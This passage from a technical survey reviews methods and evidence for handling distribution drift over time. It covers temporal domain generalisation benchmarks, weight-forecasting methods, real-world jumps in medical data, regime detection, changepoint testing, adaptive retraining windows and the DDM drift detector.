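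The best methods have similar scores. On Yearbook, FreKoo++ beats Koodos by 1.2 points, about twice the standard error of the difference over five training runs, while its lead over the pooled model is more than six times the standard error. But the runs differ only in their random seeds and all predict the same years, so they don't show how the methods would perform in other periods. Most of the figures for the other methods are identical to those in the Koodos paper (Cai et al., 2024), so the two papers are not independent tests of the baselines.

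DRAIN did poorly on the crescents and the digits partly because of how it was tested. It predicts only one step ahead, so Cai and colleagues treated all future domains as a single domain and had DRAIN generate one set of weights for it. No single set of weights can follow a figure that turns another 270 degrees during the test.

Yu and colleagues also report results for seven datasets with equally spaced periods, testing only on the last period. In these results, the last two columns show average absolute errors, and the others show error rates in percent.

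| Method | Crescents | Rotated digits | News popularity | Shuttle status | Electricity demand | House prices | Appliance energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 22.4 | 18.6 | 33.8 | 0.77 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 10.2 |
| Latest model, last domain only | 14.9 | 17.2 | 36.0 | 0.91 | 25.8 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Latest model, fine-tuned | 16.7 | 10.1 | 34.0 | 0.83 | 27.3 | 9.7 | 8.9 |
| GI | 3.5 | 7.7 | 36.4 | 0.29 | 16.9 | 9.6 | 8.2 |
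| LSSAE | 9.9 | 9.8 | 38.8 | 0.22 | 16.1 | – | – |
| DRAIN | 3.2 | 7.5 | 38.3 | 0.26 | 12.7 | 9.3 | 6.4 |
| EvoS | 3.0 | 7.3 | 35.4 | 0.23 | 11.8 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| Koodos | 1.3 | 7.0 | 33.5 | 0.24 | – | 8.8 | 4.8 |
| FreKoo | 1.0 | 6.9 | 32.3 | 0.20 | 9.2 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| FreKoo++ | 0.9 | 5.5 | 31.1 | 0.19 | 10.1 | 9.3 | 3.9 |

These results are the strongest evidence for forecasting on real data. For electricity demand and appliance energy, the best method's error is less than half that of the best baseline. But each column is based on a single future period, which for electricity demand is one fortnight.

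Forecasting can also make predictions worse. On the news dataset, GI, LSSAE, DRAIN and EvoS all predicted the popularity of articles less accurately than the pooled model. Yu and colleagues describe the drift in this dataset as slight, and there are only five training periods. A forecasting method then has little drift to predict and few examples to learn it from, but its estimation errors still affect the result.

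Yu and colleagues do not describe a separate validation period for choosing settings. They chose 32 exponential terms after comparing values from 2 to 64 on the six irregular datasets, and they used different loss weights for different datasets. If these comparisons used the test periods, the reported errors are somewhat too low. On most datasets the error barely changed over a wide range of loss weights, so tuning could change which method scores best when results are close, as on the cyclones, but it would not explain the lead over the pooled model on the crescents.

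### What the rotating crescents measure

In the continuous version of the crescents, the 35 training domains cover about 35 time units. At 18 degrees per unit, the figure turns through

$$35 \times 18^\circ = 630^\circ$$

or one and three quarter turns. The test continues from 630 to 900 degrees. After subtracting full turns, this corresponds to orientations from 270 to 360 degrees and then from 0 to 180 degrees. The crescents passed through the first of these ranges once during training and through the second twice.

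The training data contain about one domain for every 18 degrees of rotation. Because observation times are random, the nearest training orientation is on average about 9 degrees away for orientations the figure passed through once in training, and 4.5 degrees away for those it passed through twice. The average over the whole test is about 6 degrees. A method could therefore do well by reusing the right old model. If the designer knew that a full turn takes 20 time units, the method could use the model from 20 units earlier.

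The test is still not trivial, because a method has to estimate from the data how fast the figure turns and keep its predicted rotation accurate for up to 15 time units.

The baselines also behave unusually here. The latest model is almost bound to fail, since the figure turns by up to 270 degrees after the last training domain. The pooled model does surprisingly well. Its error is 13.5%, so one fixed rule works for most points at all angles. The likely reason is that the figure turns about the origin, which in the usual construction is also the centre of the circle on which one crescent lies. That crescent stays at the same distance from the origin, so distance alone separates most of the points. If the figure turned about its own centre, each location would belong to each class about equally often over a full turn, and a fixed rule could do little better than chance.

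Other versions of the crescents ask for something different:

| Version | Training angles | Test angles | Nearest training angle | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 random times | 0° to 630° | 630° to 900° | About 6° away on average | Up to 15 time units |
| Ten domains | 0° to 144° | 162° | 18° away | One step |
| 20 domains in one full turn | 0° to 252° | 270° to 342° | 18° to 54° away | One to five steps |

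The ten-domain version tests a new orientation, but only one step ahead. The 20-domain version, which Cai, Song and colleagues used for LoTiC, tests new orientations over a longer horizon. Its hardest test domain, at 306 degrees, is 54 degrees from the nearest training domain on either side.

DRAIN's error was far higher on this version than on the ten-domain one, and Koodos soon stopped following the rotation. The new orientations may not be the only reason, because Cai, Song and colleagues applied these methods to an adapter in a language model instead of a small network. Still, Koodos's low errors in the continuous version do not show that it can extend a rotation to angles it was not trained on.

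Similarly, on the rotated digits, the pooled model's error is 6.6% when the training data include every angle and 18.6% when the test angle is 15 degrees beyond the training angles, although the second version also has far fewer training images.

### Averaging on larger datasets

Liu and colleagues tested TEA on seven image and text datasets, with networks as large as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT. They trained each method on the earlier periods and tested it on three to seven later ones. For validation, they set aside a random tenth of the data from each training period.

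TEA had the highest average accuracy on the future periods, 75.8%, compared with 72.7% for the pooled model. Three further comparisons help to explain the 3.1-point gain:

- The expert for the most recent period, which is the pooled model after fine-tuning on that period, reached 74.1% by itself.
- An equal average of TEA's experts reached 74.6%, so the weights that TEA derives from its forecast added only 1.2 points.
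- DiWA, a method that averages models without regard to time, also reached 74.1%, calculated from its results on the seven datasets.

The recent expert is a strong form of the latest model, since it is trained on all past data and then adjusted to the newest. On Yearbook it came within about half a point of TEA, so most of TEA's 7.5-point gain there requires neither forecasting nor averaging over experts. On CLEAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the recent expert was no better than the pooled model, while the equal average gained 3.1 points and TEA gained 3.8.

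Older forecasting methods did well on small datasets and badly on large ones. GI had the highest accuracy on Yearbook, 96.4%, but on the five larger datasets it was 3 to 12 points below the pooled model. Liu and colleagues tested only part of GI on these larger datasets. They left out its fine-tuning stage because it would have taken 400 GPU-hours per pass through the data, and they applied GI only to the final classification layer. They ran LSSAE in full on the image datasets, and on the three larger ones it was 11 to 25 points below the pooled model.

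Liu and colleagues also compared methods that receive the periods one at a time. TEA, which kept a tenth of the old data, averaged 72.5%, EvoS 71.8%, ordinary sequential training 71.1% and DRAIN 70.6%, though on the larger datasets DRAIN forecast only the classification layer. The best method, TEA, therefore beat the sequential training baseline, which is the usual way to produce an up-to-date model, by 1.4 points.

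### A comparison without future data

A fair test must also keep future data out of the choice of settings. If a researcher tries five step sizes for an extrapolation and reports the one with the lowest error in the test year, the method has used information from that year, even if the training data included no examples from it.

Madaan and colleagues found this problem in earlier work. Time Vectors, Nylund and colleagues' method for extrapolating language model weights, used unlabelled text from the future period as well as labelled future examples to choose its settings. Madaan and colleagues also criticise the DRAIN and Koodos papers for not explaining clearly how their settings were chosen.

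To avoid the problem, Madaan and colleagues imitate deployment. At each date $t$, they look for the setting that would have worked best for predicting that date's data from earlier models, then use it to forecast from $t$ onwards. They repeat this as new data arrive, so the results cover many starting dates instead of a single split between past and future.

The comparison covers six tasks. Two use news articles from 2012 to 2016, divided into about 60 months. In one, a T5 language model learns to predict the text, and in the other it writes summaries. The T5 models have either 70 million or 770 million parameters. The other four tasks come from Wild-Time, a collection of timestamped datasets, and involve classifying yearbook portraits, HuffPost headlines, titles of arXiv papers and satellite images.

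On the Wild-Time tasks, the methods had the following average accuracies in percent, over the next ten years for Yearbook, three for HuffPost and six for the other two:

| Method | Yearbook | HuffPost | arXiv | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 92.1 | 69.4 | 42.8 | 32.8 |
| Latest model | 92.6 | 70.6 | 47.3 | 32.3 |
| Average of past models | 87.3 | 68.8 | 41.1 | 28.6 |
| Linear extrapolation | 81.8 | 66.3 | 40.7 | 12.5 |
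| Elastic weight consolidation | 92.8 | 70.1 | 43.2 | 18.0 |

Elastic weight consolidation is a form of sequential training that discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data. It was slightly better than the latest model on Yearbook but far worse on satellite images. The pooled model was slightly ahead of the latest model on satellite images but 4.5 points behind it on arXiv. No method beat the latest model on all four tasks.

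The latest model was better than the pooled model on Yearbook here, but worse in the experiments of Cai and colleagues. One difference is that Madaan and colleagues predict the next ten years, whereas the last 12 of the 40 years that Cai and colleagues sampled span roughly a quarter of a century. A recent model has more time to become outdated over the longer period, so which baseline is harder to beat depends on how far ahead a model has to predict.

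#### Why linear extrapolation failed

Linear extrapolation adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the last change in the weights to the latest model. Madaan and colleagues searched for $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. Setting $\alpha$ to zero leaves the latest model unchanged, so extrapolation would never do worse than that model if it always used the best $\alpha$. Linear extrapolation consistently did worse than the latest model, so the $\alpha$ that had worked best for the previous forecast was often wrong for the next.

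When Madaan and colleagues checked against future data, the best multiple of the last change was often below one or negative, and it fluctuated from month to month. They also tried a more stable estimate of the trend, replacing the last change with a single change fitted to the whole history and letting its size vary with the forecast horizon. The results differed from simple extrapolation by less than 1% and were still worse than those of the latest model.

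#### Shrinking the weights

Downscaling was the only method that did not reduce performance on the news tasks. It multiplies all weights of the latest model by a number slightly below one (0.957 for the smaller T5 and 0.988 for the larger) and does not predict any direction of change. Madaan and colleagues suggest that it helps because sequential training makes the weights grow, which leaves the model overconfident on new data.

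Downscaling helped only slightly when Madaan and colleagues tested the smaller T5 on summaries over two future years. Perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better) was 7.56 with downscaling, 7.58 for the latest model and 9.27 with linear extrapolation. On the Wild-Time datasets, the best factor was 1, which leaves the model unchanged. Madaan and colleagues also report one factor for all months of the news data, but don't explain how this fits the month-by-month tuning they describe. The evidence for downscaling is therefore weaker than the evidence against linear extrapolation.

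#### What the comparison leaves open

Madaan and colleagues tested linear extrapolation and averaging, but not DRAIN or Koodos, which they judged impractical because predicting every weight takes more computing resources as the model grows, and because learning a nonlinear path takes many observations, but some of the datasets have only about ten yearly snapshots.

Both reasons apply to T5, but the first hardly applies to Yearbook, where the classifier is a four-layer convolutional network. Cai and colleagues ran Koodos and DRAIN on a similarly small network for the same dataset, so a comparison under the stricter rules would have been possible.

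The rules also put forecasting methods at a disadvantage by giving them only the saved weights of past models at each date, not the past data. Koodos and DRAIN normally use the data from all periods to fit the weights and their path over time together. The study is therefore good evidence against extrapolating from saved models, but it provides little evidence about joint training. The published results for Koodos and FreKoo++, however, come from one future period per dataset, and neither paper repeats the test from many starting dates.

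### How much accuracy there is to recover

Forecasting can help only to the extent that models lose accuracy over time. Yao, Choi and colleagues released the Wild-Time benchmark in 2022 to measure this loss on real data. According to *Drift Happens*, performance on arXiv papers fell by roughly 20% when the test data came from later years. Methods for ordinary domain generalisation and for continual learning, which trains a model on new data while limiting what it forgets, closed little of the gap.

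*Drift Happens* extends such measurements to many more types of network. For each cut-off date, the researchers trained a model on all data up to that date, as with a pooled model, and tested it on each earlier and later period. They then compared its accuracy on held-out data from the last training period with its average accuracy in later periods.

On yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, the accuracy of the best convolutional networks fell from about 93% to 79%. These networks learn to recognise small local details, many of which change with fashion and photographic style. The accuracy of a small fully connected network, which has no built-in assumptions about image layout, fell from 69% to 62%. Large pretrained networks with only the final layer trained lost 8 to 10 percentage points.

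In *Drift Happens*, the convolutional networks lost twice as many points of accuracy as the small network, but were still 17 points more accurate on average in later years. Their advantage disappeared only at the longest gaps between training and testing. The paper's conclusion that the most accurate model at training time is often the least robust later therefore holds for the drop in accuracy, but not for average future accuracy.

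Results on text were mixed. On Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, the task was to predict the star rating. The squared error of recurrent networks, weighted so that each rating counted equally, rose by as much as 0.13, to about 0.82, but by 0.24 for those trained only on the earliest reviews. Networks that ignored word order started with a higher error, but it rose by only 0.08 to 0.09.

In *Drift Happens*, most networks tested on arXiv papers in seven subject categories started with an AUC of 97% to 98% and lost about 3 points. This loss is much smaller than in Wild-Time, but the tasks differ. *Drift Happens* uses few categories, includes abstracts as well as titles, and relies on a language model that had already learned much of the vocabulary.

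The accuracy a model loses is a rough upper limit on what a perfect forecast could restore. The limit is rough because later data may also be harder or easier for reasons unrelated to drift. By this measure, forecasting could restore up to 14 points of accuracy for convolutional networks on the portraits, but only about 3 on the seven arXiv categories. *Drift Happens* did not test forecasting methods, so it does not show how much of the loss they would recover.

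### No test with a jump after training

None of the 13 datasets that Yu and colleagues describe has a deliberate jump between training and test data. The crescents and digits rotate at a constant speed. The real datasets are split by date, without reference to any known break. Both house-price datasets, for example, end in 2019, just before the pandemic.

A split by date may happen to include an abrupt change. Madaan and colleagues note that the language of arXiv papers sometimes changes abruptly when a new research field emerges. But they average the results over all years, which mixes results from any abrupt changes with results from gradual ones.

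Some experiments include abrupt or irregular change, but not where it would test a forecast. In TEA's test with shuffled periods and in the crescents that rotate back and forth, the change occurs only during training. LSSAE's experiment with reversed labels comes closest to testing abrupt change, but the reversal also appears to fall within the training data. The experiment therefore shows how a method copes with a jump it was trained on, not with one that comes after training.

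Turning all 15 test domains of the continuous crescents a further 90 degrees would be an easy and direct test. A method that had learned the original rotation perfectly would be off by 90 degrees in every test domain. The pooled model's error would probably stay near 13.5%, because the new orientations also all occur in the training data. The ranking of the methods on this benchmark could therefore reverse.

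## Whether real data change smoothly or in steps

Real data change both smoothly and in steps, and one dataset can contain long trends, seasonal cycles and sudden jumps. Medical records offer some of the clearest examples of sudden jumps, because hospitals can date a change of software, a new coding rule or their first COVID-19 patient.

### Jumps with known dates

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center changed the record-keeping software in its intensive care units, and every measurement got a new code. Heart rate, for example, went from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, trained models on past patients to predict which later patients would die in intensive care. The AUC of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, fell by as much as 0.29, but by only 0.06 when the researchers grouped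 old and new codes for the same measurement.

Most of the jump therefore came from changes in how the hospital recorded patients rather than changes in the patients. Extrapolating a model's weights could not have helped, because the new codes did not exist in the earlier data. Even when retrained every year on all past data, most models using the original codes did not recover quickly. The exception was a recurrent network designed for missing values, which began to recover after about two years of new data.

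A new label definition can have a similar effect. In October 2015, the United States adopted a more detailed set of diagnosis codes, ICD-10-CM. Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, examined insurance claims for more than 18 million people and found that 99.8% of that month's diagnoses used the new codes. In a classification that helps to allocate payments among health plans, the heart attack category immediately grew by 131.5%, mainly because it now included a type of heart attack previously placed elsewhere. A second classification, which already included this type in its heart attack category, showed no meaningful change.

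The pandemic also changed the mix of patients in hospitals. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, which looks for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the week of a hospital's first COVID-19 case, the model issued alerts for 9% of patients per day. Over the next four weeks, the share rose to 11%, 15%, 21% and 23%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective operations and their remaining patients were sicker on average.

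### Slow trends and seasons

Other models go out of date over many years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, so the prediction went from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual rate. EuroSCORE still ranked patients about as well as before, so the drift mainly affected the level of risk. In principle, a forecast of this trend could have corrected much of the error.

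Language changes gradually too, and partly in cycles. In *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023) fine-tuned T5 language models on text from single years. Performance declined roughly linearly as the gap between training and test years grew. They also trained 58 models, each on news from a single month. These models did relatively well in the same calendar month of other years, and the similarity between their weights followed the same seasonal pattern.

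Averages of the January and December models also worked well for the months between them. The best mixture contained more of the January model early in the year and more of the December model later. Gradual change should produce this pattern. If the data had instead jumped once in June, the unmixed December model should have been best for the rest of the year. This evidence is only suggestive, because averaging models often helps for reasons unrelated to time.

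A steady average decline is weaker evidence for smooth drift. Suppose there are ten periods, and every model loses 10 points of accuracy when the test lies on the other side of a single jump between the fifth and sixth. Averaged over all training periods, the loss grows with the time gap as follows:

| Gap in periods | Pairs that cross the jump | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 9 | 1.1 points |
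| 2 | 2 of 8 | 2.5 points |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 4 of 6 | 6.7 points |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 10 points |

The average declines steadily even though each model loses all 10 points at once. *Drift Happens* also averages its accuracy curves for yearbook portraits over training years, so a gradual slope in those curves does not rule out jumps.

### How time resolution changes the picture

A change that takes a week is smooth in hourly data but a jump in yearly data. If a steady change of total size $C$ takes time $w$, and observations are a shorter time $s$ apart, the data change by about $Cs/w$ from one observation to the next. Each hourly step of a week-long change is therefore about 0.6% of the total. The rise in sepsis alerts was a ramp in weekly data, but quarterly data would show little more than a jump.

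Long periods can also make a jump look gradual, because a domain usually combines all the data from its period. The new diagnosis codes applied to only the last three months of 2015. If there were no other trends, yearly averages would show the heart attack category rising over two years, to 33% above its old level in 2015 and 131.5% above it in 2016.

Yearly data can also leave the cause of a change unclear. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that predicts whether US veterans will die or enter hospital within 90 days. They found no significant drift from 2016 to 2018, which they analysed separately from the pandemic. The share of high-risk patients who died or entered hospital was 18.3% for the 2016 scores, 15.7% for the 2019 scores and 14.3% for the 2020 scores.

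Based on the published classification rates, the figure for 2018 was about 18.4%. The largest fall therefore came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, which is also where the two periods that Kolla and colleagues analysed divide. The 2019 scores date from December, and their 90-day outcomes run into March 2020. Only the last weeks of that interval overlap with the pandemic, so yearly data cannot show how much of the fall the pandemic caused.

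### Looking for regimes in model weights

For most datasets, nobody knows in advance when the data changed. In *Latent States in Neural Networks* (July 2026), Kevin Guan tried to find regimes from the weights of classifiers trained on successive periods of two datasets. The first, Fakeddit, contains Reddit posts in six categories, such as true content, satire and manipulated content. The second contains Yelp reviews with ratings from one to five stars. Guan divided Fakeddit into 35 windows of 60 days, from 2013 to 2018, and the Yelp reviews into 56 windows of 90 days, from 2008 to 2022.

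For each window, Guan trained ten classifiers from different random starting weights and aligned their hidden units. Principal component analysis then reduced each classifier's weights to three numbers, which preserved about 11% of the variation. The average over the ten classifiers represented the window.

Guan fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequence. The model assumes that the data pass through unobserved states, each producing values scattered around its own fixed average. Guan allowed the sequence to stay in a state or move to the next, but not to return to an earlier one. To choose the number of states, Guan used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. This gave 11 states for Fakeddit and 16 for Yelp, though the Yelp sequence visited only 15 of them. On average, a visited state lasted about six months on Fakeddit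 and 11 months on Yelp.

If the states are real regimes, a classifier should work better on other windows from its own state. Guan tested every classifier on every other window, using macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each category equal weight. To allow for windows that were harder to classify, Guan subtracted the average score on each test window. The table shows how much better classifiers did within a state or block than outside it:

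| Comparison | Fakeddit | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| States, all pairs of windows | 0.1092 | 0.0184 |
| States, comparing pairs with the same time gap | 0.0270 | 0.0056 |
| States, also adjusting for label frequencies | 0.0272 | 0.0054 |
| Equal-sized blocks, all pairs of windows | 0.1041 | 0.0167 |

Much of the first advantage arises because windows in the same state are close together in time. A smaller advantage remains after controlling for the time gap and label frequencies. It is least certain on Yelp, where a regression with the same controls gave an advantage of −0.0003. Guan still counts this as a positive result because shuffled data usually gave lower values.

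#### Regimes or slow drift?

Cutting the timeline into equal blocks reproduced 95% of the advantage on Fakeddit and 91% on Yelp. Guan suggests that a few large shifts dominate each timeline, so any division into consecutive blocks will catch most of them. This could be right, because the blocks are only three or four windows long and a boundary is never far from a shift.

Slow drift would produce a similar pattern. On Fakeddit, two windows in the same equal-sized block are on average 1.4 windows apart, and two in different blocks are 12.7 apart. If performance falls steadily as the gap between training and test windows grows, classifiers will do better within blocks than across them, wherever the boundaries lie.

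Comparing pairs with the same time gap rules out drift at a constant speed as the explanation, but not smooth drift whose speed varies. Suppose the label frequencies change by one percentage point per window in slow stretches and three in fast ones. A hidden Markov model will tend to place its boundaries in the fast stretches. Neighbouring windows will then differ more across a boundary than within a state, even though the data never jump.

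Guan reports that the states beat the equal blocks with a p-value below 0.0001, but the test used an unsuitable comparison. It shuffled windows freely among the states, which scattered each group over the whole timeline. These shuffled groups have an average advantage of about zero, so on Fakeddit their expected difference from the equal blocks was about −0.104. States with only half the advantage of the equal blocks would probably have passed this test too.

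The number of states is not good evidence of regimes either. A model with a fixed average for each state can only approximate a slope with steps, and a longer slope needs more of them. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) reports simulations in which BIC mostly chose too many states in all seven scenarios where the fitted model was slightly wrong. Guan's final model for Fakeddit is also very flexible, with 76 free parameters for 105 numbers. Guan checked the number of states by leaving out one of the ten sets of classifiers at a time, but the other nine came from the same windows. The check therefore shows that the result does not depend on the random starting weights, but it does not test whether the result would hold for unseen periods.

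The states correspond to differences in label frequencies. On Fakeddit, these frequencies differed about nine times as much between windows in different states as between windows in the same state, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. One category, imposter content, does not appear before the 14th window. Classifiers trained on earlier windows had no examples of it, which lowers their macro F1 on later windows. Its appearance may be a real step, but the category could also have grown gradually afterwards.

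A fairer test of the boundaries would compare the states with many other divisions of the posts into consecutive blocks, using the same block lengths in different orders. If the states still had a clear advantage, their boundaries would mark unusually fast change, though not necessarily jumps. To test for jumps, researchers could resample the posts so that label frequencies follow a smooth curve, then repeat the whole analysis. A similar advantage on the resampled posts would show that smooth drift is enough to explain the result.

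Shorter windows would give more direct evidence. If the windows were ten days long instead of 60, a smooth change would appear in steps about one sixth as large, while a jump between two windows would keep its full size. But each window would contain fewer posts, so the estimates would be noisier.

### How to check a dataset

Unlike an online detector, which has to decide as data arrive, a check of past data can use observations from both sides of a suspected change. It should first establish how much neighbouring periods differ by chance. If a share is $p_1$ among $n_1$ examples in one period and $p_2$ among $n_2$ in the next, the standard error of the difference is

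$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

In the sepsis data, the share of patients with alerts changed by an average of 0.36 percentage points from week to week up to the week of the first COVID-19 case. With about 10,000 patients a week and a share near 9%, the standard error of a weekly change is 0.41 points, so chance alone would produce an average change of about 0.32 points. Between the second and third weeks after the first case, the share rose by 5.4 points, which is eight standard errors and 15 times the earlier average. The calculation is approximate because it treats patients as independent, although some stay in hospital for more than a week.

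When there is no simple formula for a quantity's noise, one can estimate it by splitting each period's data in half at random and measuring the distance between the halves. That distance can then be compared with the distance between half of one period and half of the next. For model weights, retraining from different starting weights shows how much they vary without any drift.

In large datasets, even trivial breaks are statistically significant, so the size of a break matters more than its p-value. Ellis and colleagues rejected a straight line for 58% of the 127 categories in the payment classification, but only 16% changed abruptly by a fifth or more.

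#### Comparing a trend with steps

A regression can test directly for a break at a known date. Ellis and colleagues fitted a line to each category's monthly frequency and allowed the line's level and slope to change in October 2015. They also included an effect for each calendar month to keep seasonal changes from looking like a break.

If the date is unknown, one can compare models with different numbers of breaks. Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, did this for annual temperatures in central England from 1659 to 2020. One of their criteria was BIC, which for these models is

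$$N\log\hat\sigma^2 + k\log N + \text{constant}$$

where $N$ is the number of observations, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance the model leaves unexplained, and $k$ is the number of parameters. Lower values are better. A new flat segment adds two parameters, its level and its starting date, and a new sloping segment adds a third. With 40 periods, a flat segment must reduce the unexplained variance by at least 17% to be worth adding, and a sloping one by 24%.

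Shi and colleagues preferred a model with sloping segments and a break in the late 1980s, after which warming was faster. They warn that a method that detects only changes in the average can turn a long trend into a series of steps. Ignoring the correlation between successive observations can also produce false breaks.

The comparison should therefore include models that allow smooth change and jumps together. In simulations, *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026) found that a method without smooth change between breaks detected too many breaks when the data changed smoothly. A method that allowed it was only slightly less efficient when the data really did change in steps. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) uses another mixed model, in which the underlying level $\mu_t$ follows

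$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t + \delta_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the usual random movement and $\delta_t$ is zero except at a jump. When a jump occurs, we observe only the sum of the two terms, so we can recognise the jump only by comparing it with the usual movement.

#### Testing on held-out periods

A model that describes the past well may still forecast badly, so the last check is to predict periods left out of the fitting. Suppose a quantity is 0 for four periods and 90 for the next four. A straight line fitted to these values predicts 122 for the ninth period, whereas a model with two flat segments predicts 90. If the quantity instead rises by 10 each period, from 0 to 70, the line correctly predicts 80, whereas two flat segments of four periods each predict only 55.

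Leaving out periods in the middle tests which shape fits the past, and leaving out the latest periods tests whether that shape helps with forecasting. The second test matters more for TDG and should ideally be repeated from several starting dates, as in the comparison by Madaan and colleagues. If the data are seasonal, the training periods should cover several full cycles.

The error measure can affect the result. *Cross-validation for change-point regression* (2021) shows that choosing the number of breaks by squared error on held-out data can systematically give too many or too few, even when the changes are easy to detect. A single held-out period next to a large jump can dominate the total, since one error of 90 counts as much as 81 errors of 10 when squared. Absolute errors reduce this effect, but with only nine training periods, as in the ten-domain crescents, one unusual period can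 still decide which model appears better.

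## Detecting a change and relearning

Past data alone are not enough to predict when an unforeseen jump will come, but data collected afterwards can show that it has happened. TDG does not allow the use of these new data, but the methods in this section use them to update or replace the model. Most need true labels, though some need only unlabelled inputs.

### How much past data to keep

A simple way to adapt is to retrain regularly on the latest $w$ examples. As explained earlier, a longer window gives the model more data but also more outdated data. If $d$ measures how flexible the model is and $D$ is the most the distribution can change from one example to the next, the limit on the model's extra error, ignoring constant factors, is

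$$E(w) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + Dw$$

where the first term is estimation error and the second is error from drift. The best window is the one at which the derivative is zero:

$$-\frac{\sqrt d}{2\,w^{3/2}} + D = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \left(\frac{d}{4D^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

For $d = 10$ and $D = 0.001$, this gives a window of about 136 examples, with an estimation error of 0.27 and a drift error of 0.14. The window doesn't need to be exact, since halving or doubling it raises the total error by only 11% to 14%. If the data drift eight times more slowly, the best window is four times as long and the total error is half as large.

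A jump changes this calculation. Suppose the data were stable for 1,000 examples, then jumped by an amount $J$, and $k$ examples have arrived since. In a window that reaches back beyond the jump, a share $1-k/w$ of the examples is old, so the limit becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{w}} + J\left(1-\frac{k}{w}\right)$$

As the window grows beyond $k$, this expression either falls throughout or rises and then falls. Its minimum is therefore at one end of the range, so the learner should keep either all of the old data or none.

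With $d = 10$ and a large jump of $J = 0.8$, dropping the old data is better after 13 new examples. A model trained on 13 examples is still poor, but including the old data would make it worse. After a small jump of $J = 0.2$, keeping the old data is better until about 138 new examples have arrived.

#### Choosing a window without knowing the drift

In practice nobody knows $D$. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal show how to choose a window without it. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. Before doubling a window of $r$ examples, it compares the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$. If the difference is small enough to be sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt r$, it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and keeps the latest $r$ examples.

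The algorithm has only one example from the present distribution, so it cannot measure how far a window's average is from that distribution. But it only has to determine whether a longer window would help. Doubling the window reduces the estimation error by a known amount, and the observed difference between the two windows' averages limits how much the drift error can grow.

When there are two labels, the algorithm reverses the labels of the latest $r$ examples, leaves those of the previous $r$ unchanged, and looks for the classifier with the lowest error $e$ on all $2r$ examples. The measure of change is $\frac12 - e$. If nothing has changed, the labels in the two halves conflict, and no classifier does much better than chance. If the label rule has reversed, the labels are consistent, and $e$ can be close to zero.

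With high probability, the resulting error is within a constant factor of the limit for the best window. The algorithm can even do better than one that is given $D$. Mazzetto and Upfal describe data in which the labels of two small regions keep switching, so that each distribution differs from the previous one by $D$ but none is further than $D$ from the present one. The formula above gives a short window, with an error of order $D^{1/3}$. The adaptive algorithm can use the whole history, and with enough data its error is of order $D$. For $D = 0.001$, these orders are 0.1 and 0.001.

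The algorithm needs the classifier with the lowest error, which is computationally hard to find for many types of model, although an approximation with a known accuracy also works. It also uses a worst-case estimate of the sampling noise. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) instead estimates the noise from the data, for the problem of learning how often each of several categories occurs. Earlier adaptive methods for this problem needed a fixed list of categories, with its length known in advance. The newer method allows the list to change, as when a hospital introduces new codes.

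### Three drift detectors

A drift detector monitors a stream of data or errors and raises an alarm when the stream has probably changed. Unlike with regular retraining, the model stays unchanged until the detector raises an alarm.

#### DDM

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, propose the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which needs only the model's record of right and wrong predictions. After $i$ labels, it calculates the error rate $p_i$ and its standard error, $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. While the data are stable, both should fall or level off. DDM stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, and then applies two thresholds:

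- If $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$, it issues a warning and starts to collect examples.
- If $p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$, it declares a change and trains a new model on the examples collected since the warning.

If the error rate falls again before it reaches the upper threshold, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with 1,000 examples per regime. On one dataset whose labels reversed, a neural network's final error was 48.9% without detection and 1.9% with it. Without detection, the network had learned from old and new examples that contradicted each other. Perceptrons, which are simple linear classifiers, gained little from DDM and did slightly worse with it on three datasets.

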